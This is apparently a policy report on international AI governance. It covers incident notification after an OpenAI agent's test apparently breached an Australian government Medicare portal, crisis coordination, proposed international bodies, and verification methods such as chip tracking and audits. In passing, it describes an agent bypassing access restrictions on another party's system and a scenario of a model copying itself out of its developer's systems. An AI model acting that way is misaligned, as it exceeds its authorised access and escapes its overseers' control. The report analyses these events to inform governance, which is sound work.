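If governments had adopted the 72-hour notification window that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy suggested, starting when the developer discovers an incident, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If Services Australia had then taken as long to respond as it did in September, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August.

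Those 26 days matter because, from at least 12 August until 15 September, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the government had not closed. Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said that attackers now exploit a weakness about ten hours after someone detects it, down from about two and a half years in the past. His figures may be rough, but a month is clearly too long.

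The rule would not have shortened the 55 days OpenAI took to notice the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery could discourage companies from looking for breaches, unless a containment standard also required them to monitor their tests. According to Head Topics, Australia plans to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, which should help.

The definition of an incident would probably matter more than the deadline. Services Australia rated the breach's impact as low, and a briefing for the responsible minister said it had no regulatory implications. Under a rule based on harm, OpenAI might not have had to report it. A rule based on behaviour, such as an agent bypassing an access restriction on someone else's system, would have covered it. Governments would receive more reports of minor events, but they might learn of a dangerous pattern before it caused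 serious harm.

A common rule could also separate the first warning from the full investigation. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A developer could send a short, confidential notice to the system's owner and a national contact within 72 hours and supply the details later. The rule would need a separate deadline for telling the public. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Secrecy is reasonable until the owner has fixed the weakness, but after that it could mostly protect the company and the government from embarrassment.

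Australia was responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An international rule could require each state to name a contact point staffed at all hours, but officials would still have to pass the warning on.

Australia has not yet closed the gap in its own law. In November its government announced mandatory reporting, although the recommendation behind it was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Even a strict Australian law might not help if the next agent entered a government portal in Fiji or Kenya.

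Public databases cannot replace such reports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses data from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor to show that documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news coverage, so part of the rise may reflect greater press interest in AI. It also could not have picked up the Medicare breach before journalists knew about it.

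### Calling states together in an emergency

In a fast-moving incident, governments would also need to know who may call a meeting, which events justify one and which companies must attend. The Security Council can meet quickly, but it has no procedure that settles these questions for AI.

Mengesha argues that this kind of preparation is the most neglected part of frontier AI governance. He finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models and withholding dangerous ones, and contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed. For example, existing policies have no explicit trigger or response for a model that copies itself out of a company's systems without becoming more capable, so the people involved might have to discuss this for the first time during the crisis.

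According to Mengesha, companies have little reason to fix this on their own. Preparedness benefits everyone, but the company that slows a release or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

The paper borrows mechanisms from three other fields. Nuclear regulators rate incidents on a common scale, from minor anomalies to major accidents, so that officials in different countries understand a warning the same way. Under the International Health Regulations, states must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. American agencies that oversee critical infrastructure bring its owners and operators together regularly, before anything goes wrong.

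Mengesha draws on these examples to propose a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for them. In its plan, each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and organise exercises. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

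In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had planned to report breaches by email and Services Australia had planned to check that inbox once a day, a reviewer reading the registry could have spotted the likely delay and suggested a telephone number, and an exercise would have revealed the same problem.

The paper makes its case by argument. It does not measure how well prepared any company is, and nobody has tried the registry. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or that companies might influence the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. The comparisons with other fields also have limits. A nuclear accident is easier to recognise than an AI incident, and the older systems developed over decades. Even under the health regulations, states cannot do everything they have promised.

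Mengesha considers binding global coordination unrealistic for now and suggests starting with national registries, groups of companies, or pairs of countries such as the United States and Britain. The paper supports the claim that coordination is missing, but not the conclusion that states need a single worldwide forum. The dispute over British access to American models suggests that close allies would need firmer promises than Mengesha's example implies.

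### Who could respond to a warning

A reporting system also needs someone who can act on its warnings. Amandeep Singh Gill, citing the *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes more than 80 economies as high-income and about 25 as low-income, so high-income countries would average about six teams each, while roughly three-quarters of low-income countries would have none. These figures are only a rough guide to how well a country could respond, because they don't measure the teams' size or skill.

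Services Australia has a round-the-clock operations centre and could call on a national signals agency, but it still needed five days to confirm the weakness that OpenAI had described. A government without a response team might not have understood the email, or might have taken it for a hoax. An international rule could give such a government the right to a prompt warning, but the government would also need technical help, perhaps from a regional team that several countries fund jointly.

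## What kinds of body have been proposed?

Proposals for an international AI body range from a panel that publishes evidence to a treaty organisation that could ban the training of more capable models. Most of the 2026 proposals from governments, companies and scientists fall between these two and would create a body that writes safety standards. They differ mainly on who would belong to it and what would happen to a developer that ignored it. As of early December 2026, apparently no government had published a draft charter for any of them.

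### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind published in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and other researchers, describes four possible institutions and compares them with existing ones:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what the technology can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
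- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor whether they do. Its precedents include the agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines for poorer countries.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need for safety research. Its precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share machines that few of them could afford alone.

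The UN's Scientific Panel has since taken on most of the Commission's job, and nearly all the calls made in 2026 are for something like the Governance Organisation. The other two kinds of body have fewer supporters. A Collaborative could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones, and a Safety Project could draw researchers away from the companies that have the AI models.

The typology sorts institutions by what they do and doesn't specify how much power they have. An organisation that publishes a test and one that can keep a failing model off the market would both count as Governance Organisations, but governments would find it much harder to agree on the second.

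### Bodies that gather evidence and coordinate

The IPCC is the usual model for a body with little power. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and its first report came out in 1990, two years before states adopted the UN climate convention. Its member governments nominate the experts, mostly unpaid, who review published research. Voluntary contributions from governments pay for a small secretariat in Geneva.

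Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so they can't easily disown the findings later. The approval process also takes time and can soften the language, and a full set of reports takes five to seven years. The UN's AI Panel publishes every year because its experts control the text, but governments can more easily ignore findings they haven't approved.

The IPCC also writes methods for measuring a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and the members of the Paris climate agreement later made these methods compulsory for their own reports. A scientific body for AI could likewise write a method for testing for dangerous capabilities without having power over any company, and governments could then make the method binding.

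The roadmap that Camelli and de Mooij wrote for the UN is mostly about coordination. It would be a single framework with six annexes, covering the testing of frontier models, reliable information, access to computing power, government use of AI, compatible regulation, and institutions. The annex on regulation would contain minimum rules for documentation and templates for mutual recognition. The annex on institutions would compare three ways of coordinating existing bodies (a council, a mechanism between UN agencies, and an observatory) without founding a new one. A council would presumably take decisions, while an observatory would mostly monitor and report, so the roadmap postpones the most contentious choice. Norway's government supported the study financially, and eight months later its prime minister helped launch a call for a new institution.

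In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose a permanent International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both were involved in the work of the UN advisory body that recommended the Panel and the Dialogue. Their agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build regulatory capacity. It would also give governments a trusted place to share information on frontier risks, but it would not license every model.

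Chesterman and Hall argue against waiting for a universal treaty, which they think would lead to paralysis. A coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies could start the work, and the agency could serve as a global host for the network of safety institutes. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as countries that could build momentum. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but think the work should start without waiting for them.

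This is a realistic way to begin, and a coalition of this kind could run an incident registry or train regulators without anyone's permission. Testing is harder because the countries on the list have few frontier developers of their own. To test unreleased American models, the agency would need the same consent that Britain temporarily lost in September. Chesterman and Hall see the main conflict as one between governments and private companies rather than between East and West, which is partly right, but at least one obstacle in the British case was another government.

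### Clubs that offer access to models

In May 2026 the AI company OpenAI supported a global body that the American government would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

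At the G7 lunch in Évian in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with the "international democratic community". His wording leaves out China, which means that within about a month two leading American developers had proposed bodies with quite different members.

Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that government representatives and independent experts would sit in the forum. They would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman wanted the forum to govern the AI laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

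Access to models is an attractive reward. Two weeks before the article, the American order against Anthropic had shown foreign governments how quickly they could lose it, and many would probably accept some safety rules in return for a firm promise of access. Such a club also doesn't need a treaty with penalties, because it can stop supplying a member that breaks the rules.

However, the reward, access to models, would mostly influence states without a frontier developer, which have few dangerous models to control. The United States already has the developers and their models, so the threat of losing access would not restrain it. States that the club turned away could also use Chinese open-weight models, which would weaken the reward further. To influence developers, the club would have to offer or withhold something they need, such as customers in the member states.

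Altman's forum would therefore need some other means of enforcement, which is the main concern of Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). It recommends that G7 leaders accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable, since companies could otherwise ignore them. As precedents, it cites the international standards against money laundering, where a country that fails to comply risks being blacklisted in the financial markets, and bank capital rules, which national regulators enforce.

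Brookings also proposes standards for how AI companies treat competitors and customers. These could require a company to let other developers connect to its systems, give them access to necessary computing power, and accept audits of its conduct. The concern about competition is reasonable, since a few companies control much of the infrastructure. But a body that had to settle market access along with safety would start with more opponents, and disagreement over computing power could delay a testing standard for years.

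### Canada's technology stability board

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has proposed something similar to these clubs, but with a government's support. He called for a global "technology stability" body in a Bloomberg interview in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model is the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018, so he knows how a body without legal powers persuades governments to follow its advice.

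The Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the board would evaluate AI models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This goes beyond the financial model, because the Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks before they open. A board that tested models would need technical staff, secure computers and access to unreleased systems, none of which are part of the financial model.

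On 3 December, Solomon said that the board had become more urgent and that Canada wanted to set something up very quickly. He spoke days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. When reporters asked whether the board was certain to be created, he did not answer directly and said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

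### The September call for a UN-linked institution

The call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026 has more governments behind it than any other proposal. Its key request to UN member states, in the text from the President of the Republic of Finland, is to start from what already exists and to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI systems pass capability thresholds.

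Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, including the president of the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so the signatures represented 20 countries and the Commission. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing. By 20 November the total had reportedly reached 32 states and the Commission.

The clause combines three jobs that need very different powers. An institution could write standards with a small staff and a voting rule. To verify compliance, it would also need information that developers normally keep secret. To convene states when a model crosses a threshold, it would need an evaluator to decide when that had happened, and the call does not name one.

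The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. That suggests he had inspections in mind, though the call says only that the institution would "enable" verification. The call also doesn't specify whether the institution would be part of the UN. It asks UN members to explore creating a body, which they could do by a separate treaty.

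The day after the launch, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The signatories could start without the United States, since a standards institution doesn't need every country to join, but they would then have no promise of access to American laboratories.

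Other critics thought the proposal would take too long. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, who argued that society was losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. He said a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the US government could already enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions.

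Spielkamp is right that governments have not used all the powers they already have. But the Medicare breach suggests that enforcement alone would leave gaps, because no existing law clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia. Governments could also enforce existing laws while working on new rules, and a prosecution in one country would give the others a good reason to agree on rules for containment.

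The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal wants the proposed institution to do more. It should keep mandatory registries of risks, have an emergency mechanism and examine how AI affects people, with support from an independent technical body. The official borrows the principle of "functional equivalence" from the OECD's work on bribery, under which countries may use different legal methods if the results are comparable. For AI, one country could rely on private auditors and another on a state regulator, if both reliably caught the same dangerous models. States with different legal systems could then join more easily, though someone would still have to measure whether the results were comparable.

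The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued in November, builds on the September call, which its English version names among the efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation. Of the six states that signed in Paris on the first day, all but France had already signed the September call. However, the Paris signatories agreed only to study a specific mechanism for cooperation. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the statement but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. Even a small secretariat would provide some of those people.

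### The scientists' letter on containment

On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body with a narrower task. It would keep a registry of significant security incidents and set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The scientists said the registry should eventually be public.

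The letter also asks developers to adopt strict containment immediately, before the body exists, and at first to keep frontier models "air-gapped" (physically cut off from outside networks). The scientists do not think voluntary promises are enough, so they want independent overseers to check developers.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not evidence of a threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree with him. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger isolation could have prevented. If these were engineering failures, an engineering standard could prevent many of them, so people who disagree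 about the risk of human extinction could still support the same containment rule.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may be sufficient inside the EU, but a developer's test in California can reach a server in Canberra.

The body proposed in this letter would be among the easiest of the 2026 proposals to set up, because experts know more about isolating a computer than about measuring whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Governments would still have to define which models are "cyber-capable" and set a rule for cases where a developer wants to connect one to the internet.

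### Chips as a condition of membership

Some researchers would give an international body more leverage by linking membership to access to advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could reinforce one another.

Each country would first regulate its own developers. A developer would notify its government before training a model with more than about 10^26 operations, roughly five times as many as GPT-4 needed. Over time, developers would also have to assess the risks before training, protect the model from theft, report how their data centres were used, and pass independent tests before release.

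An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national rules. Like the nuclear agency, it would share the benefits of the technology and develop safeguards. Belfield wanted it to grow in steps out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits, beginning with joint evaluations and only later trying to inspect data centres.

The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on states by blocking imports of the most advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. Belfield argues that this is practical because the chip supply chain is concentrated. Many of its steps depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that the nuclear supplier countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

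Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a public-private project. They would start with a pilot, then expand it gradually, absorb remaining projects and make agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state.

Withholding chips has an advantage over Altman's offer of finished models, because it affects countries that want to develop frontier AI themselves. But it would be least effective against the two countries that matter most, the United States, which dominates chip design, and China, which is building its own chip industry. If China could make enough good chips, it would have little reason to seek a certificate.

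The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on very large amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case. The case has also weakened since 2024, because the AI summits moved away from safeguards and the US government asked companies to withhold new models even from Britain's institute. A joint allied project now looks further away than when Belfield wrote, though the paper says that building these institutions could take years or decades.

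### Agreements that could stop development

The strongest proposals would let an international body restrict AI development, and some come from the industry. In a blog post, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic had written a week earlier that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible.

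More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a related statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international initiative to develop tools for managing the pace of automated AI research (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The employees wanted governments to be able to slow this research deliberately, which no company or country can do alone, but they did not ask for a pause.

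A different approach is to forbid particular uses or behaviours. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, warns of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and growing difficulty in controlling AI systems. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

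The signatories wanted an agreement with a clear list of prohibitions, reliable ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. According to Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*, they left the details, including the prohibitions themselves, to governments. The signatories set a deadline of the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement and will almost certainly miss that deadline.

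The most detailed proposal for restrictions is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify.

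The limit of 10^24 is about a twentieth of the computing power it took to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The coalition would stop developers from training new models of a size they passed years ago, though people could keep using existing ones. By comparison, crossing Belfield's threshold of 10^26 only triggers closer scrutiny. The limit is deliberately low because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a limit just above today's models would soon allow dangerous ones.

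The MIRI team acknowledges that under its treaty the world would give up useful capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, industry and financial markets would bear heavy costs, and inspections could leak secrets. The treaty could also create openings for authoritarian governments, though the team considers this danger smaller than it is on the present course. The team still prefers the treaty because it expects a race to superintelligence to be worse.

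Whether the treaty's burdens are justified depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably accept a very burdensome treaty, while someone who agrees with LeCun would see it as an enormous waste. The scientists' containment rule, by contrast, makes sense to both. This disagreement is probably the main reason no government has adopted anything like the MIRI draft. The United States and China would have to lead such a treaty, but the United States currently rejects global regulation and China wants wider access to the technology.

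### Membership, money and the first step

| Proposal | Members | Funding | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency (Chesterman and Hall) | Committed states, later all | Not specified | A coalition starts work without a universal treaty |
| UN roadmap (Camelli and de Mooij) | All UN members | Possible voluntary fund for access to computing power | Preparation at the first two Global Dialogues |
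| Altman's forum | Countries that join a US-led group | None reported | None reported |
| Hassabis's standards body | United States, in cooperation with democracies | Mostly industry | The United States founds it |
| Technology stability board | Canada and allies, at least at first | None reported | Talks among G7 ministers |
| September call | Open to UN members | Not specified | States explore the idea |
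| Scientists' letter | None reported | None reported | Developers adopt strict containment |
| Agency and chip agreement (Belfield) | States with certified regulation | Governments and companies, for the joint AI project | Joint evaluations of frontier models |
| MIRI draft | United States, China and others that join | Presumably its members | An American and Chinese agreement |

Funding is the weakest part of most proposals. An incident registry might need only a small office, but the British institute alone costs roughly $80 million a year, and an international body that tested every frontier model would hardly cost less. If governments don't pay, companies will have to, though this need not make the body dependent on them. American drug companies pay for much of the official review of their products, but the law sets the fees, and a company cannot stop paying when it dislikes a decision.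 Voluntary contributions from AI developers would not give the body that protection.

### How two bodies began small

Governments can create an international body quickly, as the main oil-importing countries did with the International Energy Agency. Sixteen states signed its founding agreement in November 1974, 13 months after Arab oil producers imposed an embargo. They placed the agency inside the OECD, which already had buildings, staff and a legal status, and began applying the agreement before every parliament had ratified it.

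They also gave the agency a specific task. Members had to hold emergency stocks of oil, at first enough for 60 days, and share supplies if a shortage reached 7%. Votes depended partly on how much oil a country used, so one small member could not block a decision. The others went ahead without France, which stayed out until 1992.

The International Energy Agency began as a group of oil-consuming countries, without the main exporters. Countries that depend on foreign AI models could likewise form a group without waiting for every country that makes them. They could pool their testers, agree on what to demand from suppliers and warn each other of incidents. However, the oil importers included the United States and could buy and store oil, while AI importers cannot test a model they have no access to. The group could begin with open-weight models, which it could test without the developer granting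 access.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision started with even less. The German bank Herstatt collapsed in June 1974 and left foreign banks waiting for payments. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries had set up a committee of supervisors, which first met in February 1975. The committee was already more than 30 years old at the time of the 2008 financial crisis, after which it produced its third set of capital rules. Brookings mistakenly writes that the G7 created the committee after that crisis. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel provides its secretariat. The committee has never had legal power, so its members carry out its standards through their own national rules.

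The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision first met in 1975, and within a year it agreed on how supervisors should share responsibility for a bank's foreign branches. It did not set a common minimum for bank capital, the equivalent of a threshold for frontier models, until 1988.

A small group of safety institutes could follow the same order, first settling what duties a developer's home country has to the countries where its systems operate, and then trying to agree on how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Under that agreement, the American center would have had to make sure Australia heard about the Medicare breach, and Australia would have had to name an office to respond.

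## How could a body check that its standards are kept?

Checking that a standard is kept takes four steps. A developer or its government declares what it has done, inspectors check the declaration, someone judges whether the findings amount to a breach, and a breach has consequences. Most proposals that call for verification do not specify who would take each step.

Checking and enforcing standards can be divided among several bodies. In nuclear safeguards, states declare their nuclear material, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it, the agency's board judges their findings, and the UN Security Council decides on penalties. This division protects states from an overbearing inspector but gives governments several chances to delay.

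### Certifying states instead of companies

The most detailed plan for the whole chain comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. It would work in five steps:

1. The organisation and national regulators write minimum standards, which cover what a regulator must be able to do as well as what a developer must do.
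2. Each state puts the standards into its own law. The paper suggests licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Developers would describe a training run and its hardware in advance.
3. Auditors from the organisation examine whether the state's law matches the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
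4. The organisation certifies the state or refuses.
5. Certified states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips.

A developer would deal mostly with its own regulator, so foreign inspectors would not need to enter its laboratories. A state too small to run such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly. Outside monitoring might also make the state's claims more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's work to lift inspections and pointed out that people would trust a sign less if it said the owner of the house had inspected the lift.

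### A regulator that fails its audit

Suppose an imaginary state, Norvia, holds a certificate and has one frontier developer and two large data centres. Auditors ask its regulator for the files on the five training runs the developer declared last year. The files contain the developer's test results, but the regulator has never compared the declarations with the data centres' records. The auditors ask it to do so, and it finds a sixth large run that nobody declared.

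The auditors do not need to see the model. They report that Norvia's law meets the standards but that its regulator does not enforce them. The organisation gives Norvia six months to hire engineers and start checking data centre records, and sends experts to help. Norvia's regulator still has to decide whether to fine the developer or stop it from using the sixth model, because the organisation has no power over companies.

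If Norvia misses the deadline, it loses its certificate. Its developer can no longer sell to certified states, and neither can a Norvian carmaker that used the developer's model to design brakes. Foreign chip suppliers stop deliveries. This is unfair to the carmaker, which did nothing wrong, but it gives the carmaker a good reason to press its government for a better regulator.

The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car which AI model helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They argue that trade law would generally permit the ban because it has exceptions for safety and national security, though they note that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

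A bigger problem is that Norvia is easier to punish than the United States, because its customers can buy their AI elsewhere. If the American regulator failed the same audit, certified states would have to give up models that many of their companies and ministries use every day, so they would probably look for a reason to let it pass.

The paper's partial answer is that states could be required to write the trade ban into their own law before receiving a certificate. The ban would then start automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a powerful partner would have to change the law first. But this version would be harder to launch, and if one large market left, others might follow.

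### Three precedents

The plan borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. Many other AI proposals use the IAEA as their model.

| | IAEA safeguards | ICAO safety audits | FATF reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they inspect | Nuclear material and sites, mainly in states without nuclear weapons | A state's aviation laws and its safety regulator | A state's laws and how well they work in practice |
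| How often | Traditionally about monthly for the material closest to weapons use, yearly for natural uranium | Once between 2005 and 2010; since 2013, according to risk | About every ten years in the last round; every six planned in the current one |
| What a bad finding can cost | Referral to the Security Council, then possibly sanctions | Loss of air routes to large markets | A place on the grey or black list, and closer checks by foreign banks |
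| A notable failure | Iraq's secret programme before 1991 | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 | Danske Bank's Estonian branch, 2007 to 2015 |

The IAEA has the most intrusive inspections. Its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared, but learned how large the country's secret weapons programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then began to use information from national intelligence services, and in 1997 introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

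The inspectors did better in North Korea, where they found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The board referred the case to the Security Council the next year. Despite the inspectors' findings, governments could not agree on an effective response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

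The nuclear comparison also requires caution because the non-proliferation treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The United States and China open some civilian sites voluntarily, but an agency for frontier AI would have to inspect the leading powers first. Trager and colleagues add that these powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others but disagree more about how to regulate AI.

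Aviation is a better model for certifying states. In 2015 ICAO auditors found serious faults in how Thailand oversaw its airlines. ICAO had no power to ground aircraft, but Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

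ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until they had fixed the fault.

The 737 MAX shows what such audits can miss. The United States had one of the world's most respected aviation regulators, but it had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the new aircraft. Two crashes killed 346 people. Oversight of frontier AI has the same weakness, since the companies often know more about their models than any regulator does. An audit that finds a well-staffed office with good laws could miss how much that office relies on the developer.

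Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. This is weak evidence that audits improve safety, because ICAO's compulsory audits began only in 1999, and better engines, radar and pilot training also made flying safer.

The FATF's record is harder to measure. The share of countries that comply with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so it is unclear whether they launder less. About €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the accounts of foreign customers at Danske Bank's Estonian branch while neither Denmark nor Estonia was on a FATF list. The FATF also grades states on eleven practical outcomes, such as whether authorities investigate cases and seize money. An AI auditor should also grade what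 states do in practice, because a state can pass a law that requires AI models to be tested without employing anyone who can test them.

ICAO and the FATF depend on countries needing foreign markets or banks. This pressure worked on Thailand, whose economy relies on tourism. It would probably work on most countries with one or two AI developers, though less well on the United States.

### What inspectors could check

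Even a perfect system of audits would fail if national regulators could not tell whether a developer's declaration was true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, examine how inspectors could find out. They limit themselves to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and divide the problem into four questions:

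- Did the developer train and run its models in the way it declared?
- Do those models meet the rules?
- Did the known data centres do any other large jobs?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a sensible cheat would hide a data centre, and the system would catch about one serious violation in five.

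Large computing sites are the easiest to find because they need a lot of power and equipment. Satellite images, infrared pictures and suppliers' records can help locate them. Inspectors could also visit during construction, as the IAEA does, to check the building for hidden rooms. A determined government could still put a data centre underground or under water, or spread the work over many small sites.

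Chips are easier to track than buildings if inspectors start at the factory. They could register each chip, then visit a random sample to confirm that the chips are still where their owners say. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to account for. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would deal with this by moving nearly all AI chips into declared and monitored sites. It cites the START I treaty on nuclear missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union's successors made hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Moving the chips would be a huge undertaking, and few governments would agree to it to enforce a testing standard.

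Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would then pick a few intervals at random, rerun the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they got roughly the same result. Researchers have found ways to fake such records, so inspectors would need further tests to detect fakes.

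Belfield describes a simpler check on whether chips are busy. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

To check test results, an inspector would have to rerun the tests and confirm that the developer released the same model it tested. This is much easier than proving that the developer has no other model, because the inspector does not have to search for hidden data centres.

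Finally, inspectors can interview staff. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, Meta's Llama 3 paper 529 and Google's Gemini paper 1,254. A developer would have trouble hiding a large violation from so many people, or making sure that none of them reported it. But a government could assign the work to a small, loyal group, and developers may need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research.

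### What is ready and what is not

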